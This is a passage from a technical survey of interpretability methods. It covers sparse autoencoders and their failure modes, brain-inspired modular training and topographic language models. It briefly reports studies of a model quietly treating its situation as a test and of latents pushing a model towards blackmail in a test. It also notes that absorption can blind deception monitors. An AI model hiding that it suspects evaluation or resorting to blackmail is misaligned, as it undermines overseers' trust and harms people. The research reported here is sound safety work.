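In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Others respond to sarcasm, deception or errors in code, and changing their activations altered the model's behaviour in matching ways.

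Templeton and colleagues checked how specific a latent was by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated it matched the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They chose the four latents they examined most closely for their simple interpretations. They acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether latents capture the model's computation.

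In the largest dictionary, 65% of the 34 million latents were dead, meaning that they were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million working latents. In the smaller dictionaries, 35% and 2% of latents were dead.

### The part that SAEs fail to reconstruct

The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. To find out how much the unexplained remainder matters, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model.

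The result depends heavily on the measure. Many papers report the share of loss recovered, using a model with the layer's activations set to zero as the worst case. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with the activations at zero, and is 2.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers (10.0 − 2.2)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 97.5% of the loss. But loss falls slowly as models grow, so a much smaller model might also reach 2.2.

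In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) expressed the damage from inserting an SAE into a model as lost training compute. By this estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, which can add to the damage. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the point but noted that the conversion is difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. Leo Gao also agreed, and proposed judging SAEs by both their reconstructions and how well people can explain their latents.

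Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran one of the largest tests in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), training a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% as much compute.

Better designs reduce the error but don't remove it. TopK and gated SAEs both avoid shrinkage, and the gated SAE does this by computing whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. Another approach trains the SAE to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Larger dictionaries also help, particularly with rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. Part of the error may therefore consist of features too rare for the dictionary, and these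 may be the ones a safety researcher wants to find.

### Latents that split, and latents with holes

As a dictionary grows, one latent often becomes several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, including one for the digits in such strings and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues found separate latents for the apostrophes in words like "don't", in words like "we'll" and before a possessive "s".

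These finer latents can describe the activations well. But if the number of latents for one concept depends on the size of the dictionary, we can't use the total number of latents to count the layer's features.

A related failure, feature absorption, is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. One latent seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent specific to "short" activated instead, and it also encoded the first letter.

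This happens because SAEs are trained to be sparse. Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and q of length 1, and that the word "short" has the activation vector p + q. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2α. A single latent with the direction (p + q)/√2 reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41α. It also uses one active latent instead of two, which is an advantage under TopK as well. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by not activating the "begins with S" latent on the word "short".

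Examining only the text that activates the general latent won't reveal absorption, because every example does begin with S. Finding it requires a search for examples that begin with S but don't activate the latent. This makes absorption a serious problem for monitoring, where a latent for deception might fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed a fix for absorption in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train nested dictionaries together and require each one to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest dictionary can't use specific latents that exist only in larger ones, so its general latents have to cover the specific cases too. This greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse.

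### A different dictionary from every random start

If SAEs found a model's true features, two training runs that differ only in random starting weights should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. With about 131,000 latents per dictionary, the runs shared only about 30% of their latents. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

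A low overlap between runs could mean that the layer has many more features than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection. If each run drew its latents at random from one fixed pool of features, an overlap of 30% would imply a pool of about 131,000/0.3 ≈ 437,000 features. A low overlap could also mean that the activations allow many equally good decompositions, none of which is the model's own. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

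Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that careful design can make dictionaries much more stable. When they paired the latents from different runs of TopK SAEs on language model activations, the average similarity was 0.80. Greater stability makes results easier to repeat, but SAEs that share a bias can learn the same wrong directions.

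### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

The automatic tests have the same weakness for SAEs as for neurons. Ye and colleagues found that neurons in an untrained layer scored almost as well as those in a trained one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, and the latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

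Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) turned to the dictionary itself in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used trained language models but restricted what the SAE could learn. In some versions they froze the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, and in another they let the decoder directions move only a little from where they began. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

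| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a specific fact or behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Their other experiment used artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. A few frequent or strong features can account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct the data well and still miss most of the features.

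A direction can stay near its random start and still be shaped by training. If a unit-length direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, it also has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to the start, which can point in many different ways in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even a random direction may have a recognisable theme among the texts that activate it most, because texts with similar content have similar activations.

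The comparison removes much of the support for the claim that trained latents are the model's own features, because the usual scores would have been almost the same if the directions had barely moved during training. It doesn't prove that the latents are meaningless.

### Similar descriptions, different effects

A latent can have a clear theme but a different role in the model from the one its description suggests. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) give an example from a cross-layer transcoder. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two active latents seem to represent green. They respond to similar text and raise the probability of similar words. Suppressing one changes the answer to red, while suppressing the other has no effect. The second latent matters when the model writes green as a hexadecimal colour code.

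The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5. When given the texts that most activated each latent, the usual basis for a description, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the latents' strongest connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the output words they make more likely improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are a small sample, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

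In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) inferred each latent's role from the weights instead of from the text that activates it. They calculated which output tokens a latent's direction favours and tested whether the top tokens were similar in spelling, similar in the model's representation and clearly ahead of the rest. About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests. Removing a latent that passed usually had a much larger effect on its favoured token than removing a comparable latent that failed.

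The figure of a quarter depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer for each test. A latent that fails may still be meaningful, since it might influence what a later attention layer attends to without favouring any particular word. But a method that assigns every latent a short verbal description can easily miss such roles.

### When could an SAE find the true features?

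Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyze the problem mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that the true features are independent and that the model compresses them with a matrix W, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They leave out biases and the L1 penalty, and use the same directions for encoder and decoder. When the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the best SAE uses the directions of the true features.

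Even then, an SAE can get the features wrong. In one of their examples, one feature has its own dimension and two others point in opposite directions along another. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive. The reconstruction is still exact because the two opposed features had already cancelled to 0.2 in the activations, so the mistake doesn't show up in the training loss.

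In the triangle example above, when the true values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector. But the SAE doesn't return those simpler values either, because its encoder is only a weighted sum and a ReLU.

Cui and colleagues also prove that the true directions are the best solution if the features are extremely sparse and no two directions have a positive dot product. If there are also exactly as many latents as features, the true directions are the only best solution. In the limit of extreme sparsity, at most one feature is active at a time, so features can't cancel each other.

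Neither condition fits a large language model well. The Sonnet dictionaries had up to about 300 active latents on an average token, so although each latent is rarely active, the model almost never has just one active. Also, m dimensions can hold at most 2m directions with no positive dot products between them, and these dictionaries had millions of latents. The proof therefore covers a mild form of superposition and can't explain why SAEs seem to work on large models.

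For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving the more polysemantic dimensions less weight in the reconstruction error. They report that this makes the latents more monosemantic and interpretable. The reweighting can't restore information that the model's compression has already removed.

### Dictionary methods in late 2026

The two best-known industrial interpretability groups have moved away from trying to decompose a whole model. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a more direct use. Earlier that year, the team had reported that simple linear classifiers on the activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on SAE latents. It had also made SAE research a lower priority.

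Anthropic's team followed a similar course. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly focused on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to catch misbehaviour. The team also needs to investigate actual incidents, which requires answers about one event rather than a full account of the model. Lindsey considers a complete account difficult to achieve and sees more immediate promise in tools that translate activations into text.

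One such tool is an autoencoder without a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction match the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped researchers find cases in which the model treated its situation as a test without saying so. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

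Researchers still use dictionaries regularly. Anthropic's comparison of the "green" latents dates from May 2026, and the same method helped its researchers find which of several desperation-related latents could push a model towards blackmail in a test. In November, Shone and Dunlap still counted SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools, along with residual stream directions and models that describe activations (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026).

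Their own work is part of a renewed interest in neurons. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons can still be polysemantic, since a neuron can contribute different concepts on different occasions. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and so now study a second model, the SAE, unnecessarily. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support it with a study of one large model, where most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

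### What an SAE leaves as it was

Even a perfect dictionary would leave the model's neurons polysemantic, because an SAE only reads their activations. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text still responds to all four after Bricken and colleagues have trained an SAE on its layer, and the model's weights still connect polysemantic neurons. A latent for Korean text is a direction across many neurons, so suppressing it means changing many neurons at once. Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct also continues to influence the output.

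A dictionary is also specific to the activations it was trained on. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet covers one layer of one version of the model. For a newly trained model, researchers have to collect activations, train another dictionary and work out what its latents mean. By contrast, Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the model's own neurons need no additional training.

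## What happens when training penalises long connections?

In a brain, a long nerve fibre takes up more space, uses more energy and delays signals more than a short one. Connection length has no such effect in an ordinary artificial network. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change anything the network does, so nothing in training favours connections between neighbours. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, conjectured that this difference explains why brains are so modular and artificial networks are not. A module here is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak ones to the rest of the network. Their method, brain-inspired modular training, gives each neuron a position and adds the length of its connections to the loss.

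### How the method works

The neurons of each layer sit in a row, and the rows are parallel. Training minimises

L = L_pred + λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

where L_pred is the ordinary prediction loss, wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases add a similar but smaller cost. The distance is

dᵢⱼ = A|xᵢ − xⱼ| + y

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the neurons' positions along their rows, and y is the gap between the rows. If A is zero, all connections have the same length wherever the neurons are, so the formula becomes a plain L1 penalty on the weights.

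With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.0 for a weight of 0.5 over a distance of 4, and 0.5 for the same weight over a distance of 1. The penalty also pushes the longer connection towards zero four times as hard. Training therefore keeps a long connection only if shrinking it would raise the prediction loss quickly.

Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, so it has trouble replacing a useful long connection with a shorter one. It would have to weaken the old connection while building a copy elsewhere, and the predictions could get worse along the way. The method therefore also swaps neurons. Suppose P and Q are neurons in the same layer. P has a weight of 0.5 from an input at distance 4, and Q has a weight of 0.1 from the same input at distance 1. The penalty on these two weights is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1. Swapping P and Q, along with all their weights and biases, reduces this penalty to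 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9. The network still computes the same function, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order.

Trying every ordering of the neurons would take far too long, so in most of the experiments, the algorithm picks the neurons with the largest total weights in each layer every 200 training steps. It tries each of them in every other position in the layer and makes the swap that most reduces the penalty, counting all incoming and outgoing connections.

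### Results on small tasks

Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested the method on eight small problems, all of which they could run on a laptop processor in at most two hours. Lower is better for the losses in the table, and higher is better for the accuracies:

| Task | What the penalised network looked like | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with no inputs in common | Two separate modules | Loss 0.0058 | Loss 0.0074 |
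| Three sums of squares | Three active neurons in one layer, matching the three squares | Loss 0.000011 | Loss 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points | One active neuron in a late layer, which tracks the squared distance | Loss 0.00012 | Loss 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Six useful hidden neurons | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Three parallel modules | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Nine active embedding coordinates | 100% | 100% |
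| Inferring a multiplier from one example | A very sparse two-layer transformer | Loss 0.000072 | Loss 0.00018 |
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | Sparse, mostly local connections | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The researchers describe the drop in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the classification tasks, but on the formulas the loss rose by a factor of 1.3 to 11, though it stayed small in absolute terms.

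The formula tasks produced the cleanest neurons. In the sums-of-squares task, the network had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and it computed each square once and reused it. But these tasks involve only a few useful intermediate quantities, and the network had plenty of neurons, so it did not have to store several features in one neuron.

In the addition task, the network adds two numbers and returns the remainder after dividing by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11. It represents each number with 32 coordinates, which feed an MLP with two hidden layers. Two of the three modules arranged the numbers in circles, and the third arranged them in a bow tie. Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. The researchers compare the modules to voters in a majority vote, but each module probably supplies only part of the evidence, because two accurate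 voters would still have agreed on the right answer after the third was removed.

The layout also depends on chance. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights visibly changed the later connections of the addition network, but the overall tree shape remained.

In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Gan and Tegmark averaged their results over five random seeds and measured modularity with Newman's method, which divides the neurons into groups. Modularity is the share of connection weight inside groups minus the share expected by chance. Two equal groups with no connections between them therefore have a modularity of 0.5 (1 minus 0.5). On every task, their networks scored higher than networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty. The measure uses only the connections, so it doesn't show what any neuron responds to.

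### A small transformer, but no ordinary text

The transformer in the table had two layers, one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. It received a number x₁, the product wx₁ for an unknown multiplier w, and a second number x, and had to predict wx. After training, only a few neurons and residual stream coordinates remained active. In the last block, several coordinates were correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of coordinates encoded it nonlinearly. So even a very sparse network with short connections spread one simple variable over several units.

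Transformers also restrict swapping. All layers share the residual stream, so two of its coordinates must be swapped in every layer. Attention units can be swapped only within the same head, though whole heads can also be swapped. The researchers removed layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream, because it conflicts with sparsity. This worked in a two-layer model, but they left a principled solution to later work.

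Liu, Gan and Tegmark also left language models to later work, and suggested fine-tuning an existing model with their method. No published experiment seems to have applied the method to ordinary text.

### Does locality or sparsity do the work?

The method makes networks both sparse and local, and either could make them easier to analyse. Nainani (2024) tried to separate the effects of sparsity and locality in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, training five versions of a digit classifier and searching each for two circuits. One circuit was supposed to detect closed circles, which distinguish an 8 from a 3, and the other was supposed to detect straight lines, which distinguish a 4 from a 9.

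The search used activation patching, one neuron at a time, from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3. It kept the neurons in each layer that moved the output furthest towards that for the 8. The table shows how far each circuit's outputs (logits) differed from those of the full network, with 95% confidence intervals, and what share of the connections the circuit contained. Lower is better in both cases:

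| Training | Circles: difference | Circles: connections | Lines: difference | Lines: connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.4% | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 1.6% |
| L1 with distance, no swaps | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.8% | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 1.9% |
| L1 with swaps, no distance | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 3.7% | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 4.2% |
| L1 only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 4.5% | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 4.4% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 13.7% | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 13.7% |

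Most of the improvement in the circuits' outputs comes from sparsity. The L1 penalty alone reduced the difference from 8.94 to 2.34 for circles and from 7.12 to 1.38 for lines. Adding distance and swaps helped further with circles but had no measurable effect with lines. Their clearest benefit was smaller circuits, with about a third as many connections as those from the L1 network. The search was less than 2% faster.

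The confidence intervals come from resampling images for a single trained network of each kind, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The row for L1 with swaps gives a rough idea of that variation. A plain L1 penalty doesn't depend on the neurons' positions, so swapping neurons should have almost no effect on what the network learns. Yet the results with and without swaps differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines, in opposite directions. The full method's gain for circles, 1.07, is well above both differences.

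Removing the distance term also weakens the penalty. In the original MNIST experiment, a connection straight across the gap between layers had a length of 0.5, and the longest connections were several times longer. With A set to zero, every connection has a length of 0.5. Without a larger λ to compensate, the L1 network is under less pressure to become sparse, so some of the apparent benefit of locality may come from a stronger overall penalty.

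A fairer test varies the strength of both penalties and compares networks that are equally sparse. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) did this with recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their hidden neurons' activity back into the same neurons at the next step. With the neurons on a two-dimensional grid, the distance penalty gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active neurons than L1 did. With the neurons in a single row, or on a harder set of 84 tasks, the two penalties gave similar trade-offs. In these networks, keeping connections short therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, beyond the loss from sparsity, but it didn't consistently improve accuracy over L1.

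*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) used a much stricter constraint and lost more accuracy. The size of each weight is the inverse of the distance between two neurons, and training moves the neurons instead of adjusting the weights separately. A network with 2,048 hidden neurons reached 92.2% on MNIST, compared with 97.5% for an ordinary network of the same width. An ordinary network with only 14 hidden neurons, and about as many trainable parameters as the spatial one, reached 94.3%. Moving one neuron changes all its connections at once. Because no distance is infinite, no weight can be exactly zero without separate pruning.

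### Modules that share a place and a function

Liu, Khona and colleagues tested whether neurons that do similar work end up close together. They placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share some steps, so a network can reuse the same neurons for several of them. The researchers measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task and grouped neurons with similar profiles into functional clusters.

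About 100 neurons remained important, and those in the same cluster tended to be neighbours. To test this, the researchers counted the neurons that had no neighbour from their own cluster and compared that count with the counts from 10,000 random rearrangements of the important neurons. Networks trained with the distance penalty and swaps had significantly fewer isolated neurons than the rearrangements. Networks with an L1 penalty or no penalty did not, as expected, because a neuron's position has no meaning in them.

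*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) offers better evidence about what modules do because it reports interventions on them. The researchers trained small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, to move an agent to a target in simple grid worlds, in some cases while avoiding moving obstacles. They replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, which favours one large weight over several small ones. For connections with a distance of 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of log 3 = 1.10.

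As the penalty grew, the networks separated into modules for different directions of movement. In one example, disabling a module by setting all its parameters to −50 reduced up and down movements by 95%. Reversing the signs of its parameters instead made the agent move the wrong way, and the ratio of successful to failed up and down movements fell from 37:1 to 1:103. The modules were less clearly separated in a less strongly penalised network, where disabling one module cut movements along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other cut movements along its own axis by only 42%.

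At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average success fell by 0.8% in the task of reaching one of two keys, and by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two tasks with obstacles. The networks had roughly 90% to 97% fewer parameters than unpenalised ones. Both modules in the key task used the input that identifies the correct key, however strong the penalty was, because the task required them to share it.

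### What neurons inside a module respond to

Soligo and colleagues chose to study modules partly because individual neurons are rarely meaningful. Disabling a module can show that it controls vertical movement, but a neuron inside it might still respond to the positions of both the goal and an obstacle.

The strongest evidence that short connections and mixed neurons can coexist comes from spatially embedded recurrent networks, which Achterberg and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, lists the properties that such networks develop, including modular connections and mixed selectivity, in which a unit responds to more than one task variable.

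The networks in the later study have 100 neurons in a three-dimensional box. Their penalty multiplies each weight by the distance it spans and by its communicability, a measure of how easily signals can travel between two neurons along all routes. In one task, a network receives the location of a goal in a corner of a grid, stores it through a delay, and then selects which of two options is closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues found that networks with a plain L1 penalty also became more modular during training, but less so than the spatial networks. The strong weights in the L1 networks were not concentrated in short connections.

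Mixed selectivity is similar to polysemanticity but not identical. To choose, the network has to combine two variables, the remembered goal and the available options. A neuron that fires only when the goal is at the top right and one option is "right" responds to both variables, but it may represent a single useful feature, that "right" is the correct choice. Mixed selectivity is therefore evidence that a cost on connection length doesn't give each variable its own neuron, but not that the neurons combine unrelated features.

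Units of this kind are also common elsewhere. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* describes a trained recurrent network in which about 22% of units responded to both the task rule and the stimulus. Brains, which inspired the penalty, also have such neurons. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) recorded them in two regions of the monkey cortex (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*).

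The penalty discourages neurons that mix features from distant modules, but not neurons that mix features within a module. Suppose, for example, that one feature has its input and output at position 0, another has both at position 4, and all weights are 1. A single neuron at position 2 that handles both features has four connections, each spanning 2 units sideways, for a sideways penalty of 8. Two separate neurons at positions 0 and 4 have no sideways penalty. If both features instead have their inputs and outputs at position 0, one shared neuron and two separate ones incur the same penalty, apart from a slightly lower bias penalty for the shared neuron.

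In a language model, even the first effect might be weak. Features are usually spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, so two unrelated features would be equally far from a neuron unless training also gave them separate places in the stream.

The L1 part of the penalty should help reduce the polysemanticity that arises when features don't line up with neurons. Turning a feature by 45 degrees replaces a weight of 1 with two weights of about 0.71, which raises the L1 penalty from 1 to about 1.41. Liu, Gan and Tegmark suggest that this is why the circles in their addition network lined up with individual coordinates without further processing. But Lecomte and colleagues found that the same kind of penalty can leave two features on one neuron by accident, even when other neurons are free.

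The penalty could also make a shortage of neurons worse, because it removes neurons as well as connections. Nainani warned that modular training might leave so few connections that all the remaining neurons become polysemantic. The circuits found in such networks would then be small but still hard to interpret. The digit experiments didn't test this, and Nainani left the effect of modularity on superposition to future work. A direct test would need a layer with more features than neurons, trained with and without the distance term at the same level of sparsity.

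## What happens when neighbouring neurons are trained to be alike?

A penalty on long connections encourages neurons that work together to sit close together. Topographic models reach a similar layout by placing units on a grid and training nearby units to respond alike. The idea comes from the brain's cortex, much of which has patches of neurons with similar responses, such as those that respond mainly to faces. Neurons with similar responses tend to work together, so placing them side by side should also keep the wiring short.

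TopoLM, the TopoNets and Topoformer are language models in which neighbouring neurons are trained to be alike. They use different methods and give positions to different parts of the transformer. Only the TopoNets give positions to the hidden neurons of the MLP layers.

### A loss on activations

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) adds a spatial loss to the training of a transformer similar to GPT-2 small. Each attention layer and each MLP layer outputs a vector of 784 numbers, which the researchers placed on a 28 × 28 grid. The grid units are therefore coordinates of what a layer adds to the residual stream, and the MLP's hidden neurons are not on the grid.

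The spatial loss for layer k is

SLₖ = ½(1 − corr(rₖ, dₖ))

Here rₖ lists the correlation between the activations of each pair of units over a batch of text, dₖ lists the inverse of the distance between the units in each pair, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The loss is 0 if the activation correlations rise linearly with inverse distance, and 1 if they fall linearly with it.

Suppose that units A, B and C sit in a row, one step apart. The inverse distances are 1 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. Different correlations then give these losses:

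| Correlation of A and B | Correlation of B and C | Correlation of A and C | Spatial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the last row, the loss is zero even though all three correlations are weak and nearly equal. The loss only compares the pattern of correlations with the pattern of distances, so it doesn't require neighbours to be very similar.

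At each training step, the method calculates this loss in five randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer, each reaching five units in every direction. The loss therefore directly constrains only units that are near each other. The total loss is the usual next-token loss plus 2.5 times the spatial loss of every layer. Smaller factors produced too little topography, and larger ones made the model's predictions worse. Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM on a 10-billion-token sample of web text, along with a control model that differed only in having no spatial loss.

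Each layer has its own random arrangement of the 784 outputs. When the researchers used the same arrangement in every layer, the residual stream carried a single spatial pattern from layer to layer, and the layers did not form their own maps.

The spatial loss also gives the outputs a privileged basis, which they normally lack. Rotating a layer's output would change the correlations between its coordinates, and therefore the spatial loss, so training favours particular axes in the output. Training puts no such pressure on the hidden neurons that produce the output.

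### A loss on weights

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) instead applied a loss called TopoLoss to the weights. In their language models, it acts on W₁, the matrix of input weights to the MLP neurons. They chose this matrix because Geva and colleagues had described MLP layers as the model's memory for facts and patterns.

Each neuron's row of W₁ becomes one position on a sheet that is as close to square as possible. A layer with 3,072 neurons, for example, gives a sheet of 48 × 64. For each input dimension, the sheet has a map that shows how strongly every neuron reads from that dimension. The method blurs each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and then enlarging it again. The loss rewards maps that resemble their blurred copies:

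L_topo = −(1/N) Σᵢ (Cᵢ · C′ᵢ) / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖C′ᵢ‖)

Here Cᵢ is one of the N maps and C′ᵢ is its blurred copy. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are proportional. The total loss is L_training + τL_topo, where τ sets the strength of the topography.

Suppose a row of six neurons has weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) from one input, and blurring replaces each group of three weights with its average. The blurred copy is identical to the original, so the similarity between them is 1. If the same weights are scattered as (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), the blurred copy is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and the similarity falls to 0.75. Training can raise it again by making the weights of neighbouring neurons more equal. Neighbours then respond to similar directions in the residual stream, so their activations become similar too.

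Deb and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, on Wikipedia. One was a baseline without TopoLoss, and the others had τ set to 1, 5, 10 and 50. They also trained four NanoGPT models of about the same size on 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a baseline, and the others had τ set to 0.5, 1 and 50.

### Local connections inside attention

Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, changed the architecture of the attention layers and added no spatial loss. For each token, an attention head computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much weight the second token receives. The head then adds up the values of all tokens using these weights. Topoformer places the dimensions of the three vectors on a square grid and computes

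softmax(QMKᵀ/√d) V W_local

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the number of dimensions. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An ordinary attention head has no M, and its output matrix can connect any value dimension to any output dimension.

M contains only zeros and ones, and it replaces each entry of the query with the sum of a local group of entries. In a small example from the paper, M adds the first and second entries of a three-entry query, the second and third, and the first and third. The query (1, 2, 0) then becomes (3, 2, 1), and its dot product with the key (1, 0, 1) is 4, compared with 1 without M. Entries with opposite signs would cancel in these sums, which favours neighbouring dimensions that vary together.

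W_local connects each output dimension only to value dimensions near it on the grid. Binhuraib and colleagues had to start its weights at large positive values for clear maps to develop. They also used a single attention head per layer, because with several, each head would have had its own arrangement.

They first trained one-layer models to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT on books and Wikipedia for 12 hours. BERT is a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides.

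### Measuring the clusters

Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, a common statistic for spatial data:

I = (N/W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of units, xᵢ is the value at unit i and x̄ is the average value. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if units i and j touch, including at a corner, and 0 otherwise. W is the sum of these weights.

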